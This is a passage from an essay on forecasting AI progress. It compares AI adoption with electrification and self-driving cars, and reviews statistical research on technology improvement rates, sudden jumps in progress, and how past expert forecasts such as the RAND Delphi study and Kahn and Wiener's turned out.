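Surveys of businesses fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than counts of individual users do. On one Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). By OpenAI's counts, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. ChatGPT's users therefore doubled about every eight months, while the share of firms using AI grew by only about a fifth in eight months.

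Even the slower figure is fast compared with electricity. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach half in early 2031. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve instead, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. If AI does the same, half of firms will use it by about the end of 2029. Electric motors took roughly ten years to go from 22 to 50 per cent of factory power, so on either projection AI would cover the same range in a third to half the time.

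Eight months is a short period to extrapolate from. If the true rise was three points rather than four, the date projected by a straight line moves from early 2031 to late 2032.

The comparison also makes AI adoption look faster, because the two percentages measure different things. The survey counts firms that use AI, so a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI. The electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors. If the census had counted every factory that owned an electric motor, electrification would probably have looked much faster. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the share of a firm's work that AI does, which neither the survey nor OpenAI's count measures.

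Individuals can adopt AI faster than companies, which may have to protect customers' data, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A person needs only a phone and a few minutes, and somebody who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as a weekly user. Some employees surely use AI at work without telling the manager who fills in the survey, which would make the figure for firms too low.

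The better guide therefore depends on what is being forecast. User counts are more relevant to how soon people will try a new AI ability for themselves. The factory record suggests that productivity gains would lag behind even a good measure of adoption, since electric motors supplied half of factory power before output per hour began to rise quickly.

### Promises about self-driving cars

Self-driving cars rely on AI, so they are a closer precedent than factory electricity. In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan. A computer steered for 98.2 per cent of the 2,849 miles, while the researchers worked the pedals. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's 132-mile desert race. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

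Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them named a year no later than 2025, and he reports that none has come true, even late. He collected them to show how strong the hype was, so they aren't a fair sample of what experts expected. But these executives ran or invested in the companies doing the work, and a forecaster who trusted them would have expected self-driving cars too early.

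Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Most of them state that something will happen no earlier than a given year.

| Brooks's prediction for the United States | No earlier than | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Brooks does not count existing services, because people help the cars remotely |
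| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo operates in five and has promised five more in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like this, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet due |

A prediction of this form can fail only if the event comes early, so most of Brooks's successes are weaker evidence of his accuracy than they seem. The hardest test so far is his prediction for 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service that looked and felt like the one he had described, eight years before his date. He doesn't score this as a miss. In 2025 he added a category for technologies that appear to have arrived but depend on people whose involvement the companies don't disclose.

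His objection has some substance. Remote staff don't steer a Waymo, but they tell it what to do when it can't handle a situation on its own. The companies don't publish how often this happens, and Brooks reports a common belief that it is every few miles. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. After two dozen rides in 2025, Brooks complained that the cars rarely dropped him right at his house. Still, a passenger in San Francisco can summon a car with nobody in it, and by that standard he was too pessimistic. His score depends on whether the forecast was about replacing the driver or everyone who helps the car.

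Brooks's prediction about electric cars is a useful contrast. He wrote that they would make up 30 per cent of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. The share was 10.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were hurrying to claim an expiring tax credit. He now says he was far too optimistic. Electric cars worked well and were already on sale, so the slow growth came from adoption and had little to do with missing capability.

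Driverless taxis are still very rare. Brooks cites an estimate of about 1,800 Waymo cars in August 2025, less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the cars in the United States. But rides have grown quickly from this small base. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. A forecaster in 2020 who expected the next five years to be as slow as the previous 25 would have missed this growth.

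Waymo's rivals have done much worse. General Motors' Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city. It suspended operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front of each. In October its chief executive promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, but in November he cut the target to doubling the fleet. Amazon's Zoox gives free rides in parts of two cities. An average across these companies would hide how far ahead Waymo is, so a forecast of when a technology first becomes available should be based on the leading company.

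### Why each further reduction in failures costs more

On the 1995 trip to San Diego, a person had to steer for only about 51 of the 2,849 miles. Nobody could know in advance which 51, so a driver had to sit at the wheel the whole way. A self-driving system that can handle nearly all driving still saves no labour until it can handle the rest, or at least stop safely and call for help.

Engineers usually fix the common failures first because they see them every day. The remaining failures come from situations that are each rare, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others. In November 2025, an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house. The truck's driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out beyond the truck, and Brooks had to stand in the car's path to keep it back. A programmer could program the cars to handle overhanging pallets,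 but most cars would drive a very long way before they encountered another. Each fix therefore prevents fewer failures than the one before, even if it takes as much work.

Testing also requires more driving as failures become rarer. Suppose a car fails once every *N* miles on average, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it drives *m* miles without a failure is *e*<sup>−*m*/*N*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3*N*. Engineers therefore need about 3*N* miles without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the car fails less than once every *N* miles. If *N* is 1,000, they need about 3,000 miles. Every tenfold improvement requires ten times as much driving to confirm.

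Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person for every 80 million miles driven. To show that an automated car has a lower death rate, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars that each drove 150 miles a day would take 44 years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 1,800 would take about two and a half. A major change to the software could make some of the earlier miles irrelevant. Testing therefore speeds up as the service grows. Less serious crashes are more common, so they give useful evidence sooner.

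Real failures are also correlated. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that staff fell behind. Cars waited and blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. The same number of requests spread over a year would have caused little trouble. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could decide for themselves. That would reduce the backlog but also remove a human check.

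How far this applies to other AI tasks depends on whether someone can catch a mistake before it does harm. A programmer can test AI-written code and reject it if it fails. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. In such work, a system that fails one time in ten can still save a lot of time, so its makers don't need to remove rare failures before people use it.

The problem is much closer to driving when a system acts immediately and its mistakes are hard to undo, as with a program that can move money or delete a company's records. The same field can include both these tasks and ones that are easy to check. For example, people can easily check a program that an AI system writes, but they can't easily check the system's work as it installs that program on a hospital's computers at night. A forecast for "software engineering" or "medicine" as a whole will therefore mix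 tasks that AI can take over early with tasks that it may not take over for many years.

The AI Futures Project suggests that future AI could avoid some of this work. It argues that teenagers learn to drive within hours because people can learn from very little data. One reader doubted this, suggesting that learners may already have much of the necessary skill, perhaps from birth, and only need to connect it to the controls. The reply was that an AI system could also reuse what it had learned, so its first 999 tasks would help with the thousandth. A car trained on loading and unloading in general might not need separate training on overhanging pallets.

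That would make a good AI driver cheaper to build, but proving that it rarely kills anyone would still take about 240 million miles, because the distance needed depends on how rare fatal crashes are, not on how the driver learned. A teenager can get a licence after a driving test of less than an hour because examiners have decades of records on how people who pass go on to drive, but a new AI driver has no such record until it has driven those miles.

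## Improvement rates measured across many technologies

People cite artificial hearts, factory motors and self-driving cars in arguments about AI because their histories are memorable, but those histories may not be typical. Several groups of researchers have collected figures on dozens of technologies, or estimated them for almost every patented technology, to find out how fast technology usually improves.

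An improvement rate is the yearly percentage gain in a technology's performance, or in its performance per unit of cost. The gains compound, so small differences in the rate become large differences in performance over time. A technology that improves by a fraction *r* each year doubles its performance in ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years. Doubling takes 35 years at 2 per cent a year, about 7.3 years at 10 per cent, and about 3.1 years at 25 per cent. The number of nerve cells that researchers can record at once has grown at somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent a year.

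We can use a rate of improvement to predict a date only if we also know how much the technology has to improve. A device that has to become a thousand times better will take 72 years at 10 per cent a year, 38 years at 20 per cent, and 10 years if it doubles every year.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40 per cent a year. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for the more general claim that a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year. If the yearly fall is *r*, the cost after *t* years is the starting cost multiplied by (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

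Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying how aeroplane factories' costs changed as they built more aircraft. Under Wright's law, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The cost is *a* × *x*<sup>−*w*</sup>, where *x* is total production so far and *a* and *w* are constants for that technology. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Researchers have since applied his law to products whose designs keep changing.

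Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested which rule forecasts better. They gathered at least ten years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer. They fitted each rule to the data available up to a given past year, then compared its forecast with what happened next. This procedure, called hindcasting, is a harder test than fitting a curve to data the forecaster has already seen. One of the six rules, which combined Moore's law with Wright's, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

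Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and reports that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

The laws perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If the total number of solar panels ever made doubles every three years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year. Moore's law describes this kind of fall, by a constant percentage each year. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades before Nagy and colleagues confirmed that it fits the data.

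If yearly production stopped growing, total production would take longer and longer to double, so progress would slow under Wright's law but continue at the same pace under Moore's. This difference matters for AI because some people expect investment to fall. But yearly production rarely shrank much in the 62 histories, so we can't use them to estimate how much progress would slow if it did.

Nagy and colleagues found that exponential improvement is common across technologies and that computing differs mainly in its speed, contrary to Bill Gates's remark that such improvement is rare and that computing had given people the wrong idea. The cost of beer, for example, also follows Moore's law, but at a much slower rate. The study also found that forecast errors varied far more between technologies than between the laws used to make the forecasts. For a forecaster, which technologies AI resembles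 therefore matters more than whether to use Moore's law or Wright's law.

The 62 technologies are not a fair sample of everything engineers have attempted, because the cost records leave out most failures. The researchers used every series they could find, but a product that never reaches the market, such as an artificial heart that failed in animals, has no record of prices.

### How quickly forecasts go wrong

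In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used cost records for 66 technologies to work out how much confidence a trend deserves. Some of these technologies appear below, and I have converted their rates into percentages.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | −44% | 14 months |
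| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | −4% | 17 years |
| American milk | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | Cost rose |

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the natural logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20 per cent more expensive this year, the forecast is for the usual yearly fall to resume from the new, higher price, not for the price to return to its old trend line.

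To make a forecast, they extend the average rate from the latest price. The size of the error to expect is given by this formula:

(Expected squared error) / *K*<sup>2</sup> = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

Here *τ* is the number of years ahead, *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record, and *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The error is measured in the logarithm of the cost. The term *τ* reflects the shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date. The term *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m* reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the average rate, since the error from a small mistake in the rate grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction at the front corrects for estimating *K* from the same record, and is close to 1 when the record is long.

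For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes. The natural logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a typical random deviation of 0.15 from that average. At that rate, it would fall by 1 over ten years, so the central forecast is 37 per cent of today's price.

The error calculation starts with *τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*, which is 10 + 100/33, or about 13. Multiplying by 32/30 gives 13.9, whose square root is 3.7. Multiplying that by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.56 in the logarithm of the price, or a factor of 1.75 in the price itself. The price in ten years could therefore easily be anywhere from 21 to 64 per cent of today's.

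With a record of only five yearly changes and the same averages, the typical error would be a factor of 3.2. The range would run from 12 to 118 per cent, so the forecaster couldn't be confident that panels would get cheaper. When a forecast covers more years than the record it is based on, uncertainty about the average rate matters more than future shocks. This seriously limits AI forecasts that extend a few years of measurements by decades.

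Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because shocks tend to come in runs, with one bad year making another more likely. When they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. This correction raises the typical error in the solar example from a factor of 1.75 to about 2.1 and changes the range to 17 to 78 per cent.

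Forecasts made more than 11 years ahead also tended to overestimate progress slightly. The evidence for this is thinner, since few of the records were long enough to test them.

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Given the average relationship that Farmer and Lafond found and the same 33-year record, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6 for a technology whose cost falls by 10 per cent a year, and by a factor of more than 7 for one whose cost falls by 40 per cent a year. But the faster technology takes less time to improve by a given factor, so both errors amount to four to five years of progress. The date of a milestone is therefore not much harder to forecast for a fast technology than for a slow one, provided the forecaster knows what level of performance the milestone requires.

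These results apply only to technologies that were clearly improving. Before testing the model, Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs showed no reliable fall. A forecaster in the 1950s couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out, and Farmer and Lafond report that experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The formula is a good guide to how far an established trend may stray, but not to whether a new technology will establish one.

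### Estimates from patents

Most technologies have no long record of cost or performance. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate their improvement rates.

They began with about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, each with both an American and an international classification. They treated patents that shared a class in both systems as one technology, and dropped groups of fewer than 100 patents. The remaining 1,757 technologies cover 97 per cent of the patents.

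Singh and colleagues next measured how central each patent was. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, which links them into a network. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Citation habits differ between fields and change over time, so they compared the real network with 1,000 copies in which they had shuffled the citations. They then ranked each patent from 0 to 1 among those granted in the same year.

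For 30 technologies, earlier researchers had measured the improvement rate directly. Those with more central patents had generally improved faster, perhaps because they could borrow more from advances elsewhere. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to these 30 and used it to estimate the rest:

Improvement rate = *e*<sup>6.217*X* − 4.974</sup> × a statistical correction

*X* is the average centrality of the technology's patents. Before the correction, an *X* of 0.5 gives a rate of 15 per cent a year and an *X* of 0.6 gives 29 per cent. A modest error in centrality can therefore nearly double or halve the estimated rate.

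The estimates run from 1.9 per cent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 per cent, for software that manages computer networks. The average is 19 per cent, but a few very fast technologies pull it up. More than 60 per cent of technologies improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year, and about 83 per cent improve by less than 25 per cent.

| Technology | Estimated yearly improvement | Doubling time |
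|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.6 years |
| Electrosurgery | 19.0% | 4.0 years |
| Catheters, stents and similar devices | 20.8% | 3.7 years |
| Medical diagnostics | 23.1% | 3.3 years |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 2.0 years |
| Data management software | 178.1% | 8 months |
| Network management software | 228.8% | 7 months |

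The doubling times for software are particularly uncertain. Singh and colleagues define the rate as the exponent in an exponential curve but report it as a yearly percentage change. The two are almost the same for slow technologies, but the gap grows with the rate. For network management, treating the reported 228.8 per cent as an exponent would cut the doubling time from seven months to less than four.

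Software and communications still stand out. Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improve faster than computer chips, which improve at 36.5 per cent a year. Computing and communications account for 106 of the 201, although they make up a tenth of all the technologies. If AI belongs with software, the typical rate for all technologies is far too low for it.

More surprisingly, the medical devices in the table improve faster than most technologies. This doesn't fit the idea that artificial hearts were late because medical technology generally improves slowly. A device can improve by 20 per cent a year and still disappoint for decades if it starts far from what patients need, or if one part, such as the lining that touches the blood, improves much more slowly than the rest.

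Singh and colleagues named the 50 largest groups of technologies, the 20 fastest-improving and the 20 slowest, and artificial limbs are not among them. Their website lets people search for others. A powered hand needs motors and batteries, which improve at 9 and 13 per cent a year, but we can't infer from these rates how fast the whole hand improves or how well its wearer can control it. Control was the main difficulty with multi-grip hands.

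The study is also relevant to whether the money now going into AI will speed up its progress. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a technology, a rough measure of effort, explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in improvement rates. They concluded that ideas from other fields matter much more than effort within a field. But this result compares different technologies, so it doesn't show whether more effort would speed up any one of them. Candle making and software might each improve faster with twice as much money, even if candle making could never match software's rate on any budget.

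These estimates are also difficult to use for AI or medicine. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term performance in software or clinical medicine. The estimated rates for these two fields, which matter most here, therefore depend heavily on a curve fitted to other technologies. Nobody chose a measure of performance for "network management", so it is unclear what a doubling in it would mean. The estimated rates for software are also higher than those researchers have observed for many actual algorithms.

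Patents also leave out much of what decides whether a technology succeeds. An inventor can patent a prosthetic hand that works in the laboratory but fails when its wearer sweats, so the rates can't be used to forecast reliability, and they don't measure adoption. Companies keep some software secret and publish other advances without patenting them. The data also exclude groups with fewer than 100 patents, which may include important new technologies, and end in 2015, before the large language models behind today's AI systems existed. Because the method gives each technology a single steady rate, it can't reveal a sudden jump.

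### Sudden jumps

A steady rate of improvement would be a poor guide to AI if technologies often leapt ahead of their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) searched for such leaps, called discontinuities. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, found a relevant measure with historical data, and worked out how fast it had been improving beforehand.

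They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In one example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

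*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust, and the paper describes all ten.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
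| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 for military loads |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
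| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | Speed of a military load | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, robust jumps. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound for technologies in general, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But some of the trends covered only short periods, so they may leave out jumps that happened at other times.

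Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the normal rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where the success of the neural network AlexNet in 2012 helped start the current enthusiasm for deep learning. But the AlexNet comparison used only two earlier years of competition results, which is too little to establish the normal rate.

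Several of the ten jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but the record for crossing the ocean didn't reflect this until 1919, when one flew the whole way about four times as fast as the fastest ships. Grace points out that anyone tracking both the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump from missiles in 1957.

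The number of jobs AI replaces could jump in the same way. Just as a nearly driverless car still needs a driver, an AI system that can do most of a job may replace nobody, then take over many jobs soon after it learns the last part. Forecasters might anticipate this jump by tracking the system's separate abilities, but not by tracking only the number of jobs replaced.

### What tends to happen around a breakthrough

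The AI Impacts researchers also noticed that the first version of a major technology is usually almost useless, though they hadn't checked systematically how often this happens. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. A message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The next working cable came eight years later, mostly because the project lacked support after the first failure. Dating the transatlantic telegraph to 1858 is therefore correct for when it first worked, but eight years too early for when it became reliable.

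Nuclear weapons are an exception, since the first ones were already devastating. Engineers normally build a crude device to learn from, but the materials for a bomb were so scarce and expensive that the Manhattan Project had to solve many practical problems before its first test.

Progress also often speeds up after a breakthrough. The highest temperature at which any material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the discovery of a new ceramic in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards. Grace suggests the initial jump may matter less in such cases than the new rate that follows it.

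Progress sometimes speeds up, perhaps because a crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make. But computer hardware has improved at a fairly steady rate through several major changes in how engineers build it. Forecasters shouldn't assume that a clumsy new AI system will stay clumsy for long, but they shouldn't count on progress speeding up either.

The researchers noticed that experts often disagreed about basic questions until shortly before a breakthrough, when progress was often already fast. Disagreement among AI experts is therefore weak evidence that a breakthrough is far away. It is also weak evidence that one is near, because experts disagree about many problems that nobody solves.

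### How much depends on the choice of measure

Critics say this kind of research can support any conclusion, because historians who are free to choose the technology, the measure and the period can make almost any history look smooth or abrupt. One critic gave the example of one person citing the Wright brothers to show that experts are too cautious, and another asking what happened to flying cars.

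AI Impacts' own results show how serious this problem is:

| Invention | Measure or trend with a large jump | Alternative with a small jump or none |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* | Size, if ships grow exponentially: about 400 years | Size, if growth itself accelerates: 11 to 13 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message: about 2,100 years | Speed of a long message: perhaps none |
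| Nuclear weapons | Energy by weight: about 7,000 years | Energy for the money: no clear progress |

One of the researchers replied that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law that all technologies obey, and that he thought he could explain why nuclear weapons were different. This is a reasonable defence of the patterns, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the count. Estimating how often jumps occur requires a rule for choosing measures, and the ten large jumps came from measures the researchers chose partly because they expected to find jumps there.

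Farmer and Lafond's results are less open to this objection. They used the same measure, the cost of one unit, for every technology and scored forecasts made without any later data, so they had much less freedom than a researcher who can pick a curve after seeing the whole history. Unit cost is still a flawed measure, because it counts a television from 1950 and a far better one from 1990 as one unit each. As Brundage observed in his review of ways to model AI progress, the right measure isn't always easy to identify.

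If many engineers have competed for years to make something cheaper or faster, they have probably found most of the easy gains, and a huge jump would be surprising. Jumps should be more common in measures that few people cared about. Grace suspects that a gun could have fired a shell 25 miles into the air well before 1918, but that nobody had thought it worthwhile. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and accepted a small shell and poor accuracy in return for range. Its altitude record reflects what the army wanted more than how fast guns were improving. A sudden rise on an AI test that developers had previously ignored may likewise reflect new attention to the test.

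Some critics would abandon historical trends and study the underlying science instead. Physicists could have compared the mass of a uranium atom with that of the lighter atoms it splits into and calculated how much energy a nuclear weapon might release. They couldn't have predicted this from the history of conventional explosives, whose power by weight had risen only about fourfold in a thousand years. But the calculation wouldn't have shown when anyone would build the weapon, because that depended on a wartime project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

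## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

When a technology has no long performance record to extrapolate, forecasters usually ask experts. If experts were much too optimistic about artificial organs but roughly right about computers, the slow progress of artificial organs would be a poor reason to distrust AI forecasts. If they were too optimistic about both, it would make sense to expect AI later than its developers do.

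### The RAND forecasts of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts about medicine and computing in the same exercise. They used the Delphi method, in which experts fill in questionnaires separately and never meet. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for disagreement, then ask again. Answers are anonymous, so a famous or forceful colleague has less influence.

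Of the roughly 150 people invited, 82 took part, and about half of them worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each answered four questionnaires, sent about two months apart. The science panel began by suggesting inventions that the world needed and could achieve within 50 years, which the organisers turned into a list of 49. Each expert then estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in various periods. The organisers used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert gave an invention an even chance of arriving, then took the median of those years. In the last two rounds, experts who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and everyone could reconsider their estimates.

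The experts came to agree more closely. For a typical question, the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Clearer wording of the questions explains part of this. The organisers first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. They later asked about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and finally specified that it would answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. That last change moved the median only from 1995 to 1990, but narrowed the middle half of the answers from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000.

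The table compares five of the forecasts with what happened. The dates for translation and artificial organs come from a chart, so they are approximate.

| Event | Median forecast | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation | About 1972 | Fluent translation of ordinary text | About 2016 |
| Implanted artificial organs | About 1982 | Permanent replacement of a whole organ | 1982 |
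| Fusion power | 1986 | A power station that supplies electricity | Not yet |
| Machine with an IQ above 150 | 1990 | That score on a standard test | 2023 at the earliest |
| Brain linked to a computer to extend intelligence | 2020 (science panel), 2010 (automation panel) | An implant that makes a healthy person better at mental work | Not yet |

The forecast for artificial organs was the most accurate of the five, and both computing forecasts were decades too early. Counting from 1964, fluent translation took about 52 years instead of the predicted 8, and the IQ score took at least 59 instead of 26. The 59-year figure is based on 2023, when the psychologist Eka Roivainen estimated that ChatGPT had a verbal IQ of 155. That date is generous, because the estimate didn't test ChatGPT's ability with diagrams.

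A different test of success could reverse this comparison. By 1970 the US Air Force was using a computer to turn Russian documents into rough English, so by a lenient standard the translation forecast came true on time. Gordon and Helmer also summarised the panels' answers as a picture of the world in 1984, in which implanting artificial organs was "common practice". By that standard the organ forecast failed badly, since artificial hearts are still rare. But plastic heart valves and pacemakers were already in use in 1964, so the forecast had arguably come true before the panel made it.

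Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the date of an event that could only happen gradually. An expert who thought a question was about a first demonstration would give an earlier date than one who thought it was about everyday use.

The panels' confidence is easier to criticise. Experts gave a year by which they were 90 per cent sure an event would have happened, typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave even odds. Applying that ratio to the medians gives 1978 for translation, 2004 for fusion and 2011 for the IQ score. By the tests in the table, none of the three events had happened by those dates.

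The experts did better on some other questions about medicine and computing. They expected simple, effective contraception by about 1970, and electronic links between shops and banks by the end of that decade. They also underestimated some changes. The population panel's median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The panel had deliberately forecast slower growth than it would have got by simply extrapolating from the past.

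In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) grouped forecasts for the year 2000 by how confident he was. He thought it virtually certain that doctors would commonly implant artificial organs, that people would have automatic translation, and that a permanent colony would exist on the Moon. He thought it very probable that fusion would compete on price with other sources of power, and that highly intelligent machines would work alongside scientists and engineers. He gave a direct brain-computer link only a good chance. He was too confident about medicine, computing and space.

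Helmer expected machines to become intelligent far too soon, though he understood how quickly computer hardware was improving. He wrote that components had become 100,000 times faster and 100,000 times cheaper in about twenty years, and he expected the world's total computing power to keep doubling every year for the next decade. He also imagined specialists around the world consulting one another through consoles connected to a central computer.

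### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

The best evidence that experts forecast computing better than medicine comes from 100 predictions in the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reported that judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the eight other fields, including health.

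*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a prediction so bad that they wondered what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

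Muehlhauser, then working for Open Philanthropy, thought this method reasonable but found it hard to say how good a score of 45 per cent was. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline. If most engineers already expected businesses to use computers everywhere, Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for predicting it. Many forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit, were also so vague that the judges could reasonably disagree. The ratings are also ranks, so averaging them is technically improper, though he doubted this changed the results much.

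Kahn and Wiener may not have meant all 100 items as predictions, because they described their book as a framework for speculation. But they also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser found further evidence of their confidence in a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from odds of five to one against to five to one in favour, or probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent. If the 100 main forecasts were more likely than every item on that list, each must have had a probability above 83 per cent. Kahn and Wiener were therefore very overconfident.

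Their success with computing is also less relevant to AI than it looks. They put "true" artificial intelligence on the list of 25 less likely innovations, alongside the artificial growth of new limbs and organs, so the score of 80 per cent does not include their forecast of human-level AI. The 100 forecasts were also spread over nine fields, with an average of only about 11 each, so changing the verdict on one forecast could move a field's score by around nine points.

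Albright asks whether trends such as Moore's law made computing more predictable than other fields. This could explain the high score, since many of the successful forecasts depended on existing machines becoming cheaper and more common. Such trends would be less useful for forecasting when machines would gain a new ability.

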